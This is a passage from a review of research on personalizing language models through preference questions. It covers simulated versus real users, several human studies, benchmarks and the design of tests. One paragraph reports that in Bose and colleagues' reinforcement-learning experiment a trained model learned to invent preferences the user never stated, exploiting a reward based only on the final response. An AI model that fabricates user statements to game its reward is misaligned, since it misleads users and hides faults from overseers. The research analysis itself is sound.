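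Simulated users also behave differently from real users in conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real users from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described each user's behavior, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using a measure that is zero when the frequencies match exactly.

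Two sets of real users with similar goals differed from each other by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.25 on coding. On writing, the closest general-purpose model differed by 0.47. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users differed by 0.41, even though its training data overlapped with the test. Simulators matched the content of users' requests fairly well, but matched their tone and style less closely. They also lacked some common human behaviours and showed others that are rare among people. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users, but combining two simulators with different habits helped.

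Part of this gap may come from the assistant, because the simulated and real users talked to different models. The study measured how people converse and did not test whether a simulator prefers the same responses as the person it imitates.

A simulator can even hide a fault in the system it is used to train. In one version of their reinforcement-learning experiment, Bose and colleagues used a more cooperative simulated user, which added a sentence or two to each answer. The trained model learned to claim that the user had said things they hadn't. In the example they give, all five questions refer to preferences the user had never mentioned, such as a liking for repetition by ear. The simulator accepted the claims, and four of its five answers contained no useful information. Training didn't discourage the invented claims because the reward depended only on the final response. The first question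 would probably have confused or annoyed a real user.

Bose and colleagues used a less talkative simulator in their main experiments, which removes this problem. But a system can still learn behavior that real people wouldn't tolerate if its simulator doesn't penalize that behavior.

### Three studies with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each compared pairs of responses to 30 prompts. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the last 15, each pair contained GPT-4o's default response and a version adapted to those weights, but the volunteers didn't know that anything had changed. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval, 57.4% to 76.6%).

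The qualities that PReF scored came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they were useful for real people. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. But the study didn't compare PReF with a pooled model. If most volunteers liked more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, 15 answers from each of them would reveal this, but so would data from earlier users, without asking the volunteers anything. Every volunteer also answered 15 questions, so the study can't show whether five would have been enough.

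Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Participants first compared pairs of responses, which FSPO used as examples of their taste. They then chose between FSPO's responses and another model's on new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the untuned model and 72.3% against a model trained to imitate varied responses from the same synthetic dataset.

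The paper gives a margin of error of 1.9 points for the first figure without explaining it. With 50 people and 11 questions, there were at most 550 choices, and even if all were independent, the 95% margin would be about 4 points. The advantage over the untuned model is still clear, though FSPO did better with simulated users, winning 82.6% of the time.

The human study didn't compare FSPO with a model trained on the same data but without any examples from the individual, which would have been the most useful comparison. With simulated users, that model also easily beat the untuned one. If it does so with people, much of FSPO's 68.2% could come from better general training rather than from the user's examples. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure how many answers FSPO saved.

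Peng and colleagues had complete judgments from 20 people, so they could measure how much a user's answers improve accuracy. They treated each person in turn as a new user and described that person's taste as a weighted mixture of the other 19 people's. Before the user answered any questions, all 19 counted equally, and the system correctly predicted 61.1% of the user's choices. After eight questions chosen by information gain, it predicted 62.1%. A model trained to judge interfaces in general scored 56.5%.

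The eight answers added less than one percentage point. Shared taste doesn't explain the small gain, since two participants agreed on only 62% of pairs on average. Nineteen earlier users may be too few to describe a newcomer well, and eight answers may be too few to find the right mixture.

The researchers then recruited 12 new people, who wrote a description of the interfaces they liked and answered eight questions, which took two or three minutes. A language model produced screens for 20 new requests, and participants compared the screens from four methods. The table shows how often each method's screen won.

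| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One screen, with no information about the user | 41.3% |
| One screen, based on the user's description | 47.5% |
| Best of 16 screens according to a language model that read the description | 50.9% |
| Best of the same 16 screens according to the preference model | 60.4% |

The last two methods chose from the same screens, so the difference between them comes only from how they chose. The preference model used both the eight answers and the judgments of 20 earlier users. Peng and colleagues credit the eight answers for its advantage, but the study didn't include a version that used the earlier judgments alone. Going by the first experiment, that version might have done almost as well. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only 12 participants, although the preference model came first in 96.8% of random resamples of the group.

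None of the three studies with new participants varied the number of questions. The earlier test of UserAlign did, and it comes closest to measuring a saving. In that test, five chosen pairs of food recommendations worked about as well as ten random ones.

### Can current models ask and judge well?

A system that needs few questions in principle could still waste them by asking poor ones. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social situations. Each model responded under three conditions: with no information about a simulated user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences.

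Asking led to responses that fit the user worse than generic ones in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%, the figure Bose and colleagues cite. Each combination averages over many conversations, so asking may not have failed in 29% of individual conversations. Asking helped in the other 149 combinations, though usually not by much. In the best one, it closed 40% of the gap between a generic response and one written from the full list.

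The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and models that asked more questions usually did better. Requiring them to ask more improved the fit on social problems but worsened it on mathematics and some science problems. Personalizing also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they were given the user's preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from having to ask about them.

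All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark also relied on a language model to decide which preferences were relevant to each problem. When three people checked 20 cases, its decisions apparently matched their majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. CAPE's tests used the same benchmark.

After asking, a system has to recognize which response suits the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 2,830 questions, each from a different person and accompanied by a list of what that person wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The most accurate judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the one that covered the list 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

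In the main test, the judges had no information about the person, so the 76% score reflects their general sense of quality rather than their grasp of individual taste. A difference in quality between the responses also helped them. Human annotators rated the responses that avoided the list as slightly less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

The results with personal information are more relevant here. Giving the judges a person's earlier questions made them less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the score without any history. With the true list, accuracy was nearly perfect. So the judges could apply a person's wishes when they were listed, but struggled to infer them from earlier questions. Ma and colleagues had only one question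 per person, so they couldn't test how quickly a judge learns from several answers.

A judge's score on the benchmark also only weakly predicts how useful it will be. When six reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their ranking by the quality of those picks had a correlation of only 0.26 with their benchmark ranking. The correlation was even lower for two older personalized benchmarks, at 0.09 each.

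The most direct comparison of synthetic and human evidence is *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026), which followed the whole process from old conversations to personalized responses, with paid annotators checking every step. Models first listed facts about a user from past conversations. Annotators judged an additional 22% of these facts problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Most of the problematic facts went beyond the evidence, such as a claim that someone was learning French based on a single translation request.

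The models then had to select which facts should affect a new response. Annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a request for a basic definition. The models' labels matched one another more than they matched people's labels, so using one model to check another would have missed many of these mistakes.

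Finally, models wrote responses using only the facts that annotators had marked as relevant. In 54.6% of cases, annotators rated the personalized response equal to or worse than a generic one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while personalization made responses from two of the open models worse. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did. Several open models rated responses higher when they explicitly mentioned the user's interests, but this made little difference to the annotators' ratings.

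Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. There is room for improvement, even though the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.325 with one another. By a standard calculation, a model that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common could reach a correlation of about 0.57 with one annotator's ratings and 0.77 with the average of all three, because averaging removes some of the noise. However, 1,101 ratings may not be enough training data to achieve this.

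The annotators were also judging responses meant for somebody else. They could tell whether a remark about the user's job seemed forced, but not whether the user would have welcomed it. The results are good evidence that language models are unreliable judges of personalization, but weaker evidence that users gain nothing from it.

### What would a convincing test look like?

A test of question savings has to vary the number of questions, and one interview could cover several numbers. After a participant gives ten answers, the system writes one response from the population average, one using the first two answers, one using the first five and one using all ten. The participant then ranks them without knowing which is which. A second group gets random questions instead of chosen ones. If five chosen questions produce responses as good as ten random ones, the saving is five questions. If the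 population average does just as well, asking questions didn't improve the responses.

Testing whether the savings hold with real users takes far more people than most studies have had. PReF's margin of error was about 10 points with 28 volunteers. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it to 3 points would take nearly 300. The differences that matter may be that small. In PRISM-X, the personalized model led the pooled one by only 3.3 points on first responses.

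Some participants should come back after a few weeks and repeat part of the test without seeing their earlier choices. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their participants to review pairs on which the group had split almost evenly, and the participants kept 92.7% of their choices. They could see their earlier choices, so this figure probably overstates their consistency. A prediction accuracy of 62% is hard to interpret without such a retest, because the best achievable score depends on how consistent the participants are. A return visit would also show whether what the system learned about them still fits.

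The test should measure burden in the same sessions as quality. Peng and colleagues say they don't know how many comparisons people would complete in ordinary use, and paid participants can't settle this because payment gives them a reason to finish. Suppose 60 out of 100 users like the response they get without any questions. When they are asked ten questions first, 15 give up, and 68% of the remaining 85 like their response. Only about 58 of the 100 users end up with a response they like, but counting only those who finished would show an eight-point improvement.
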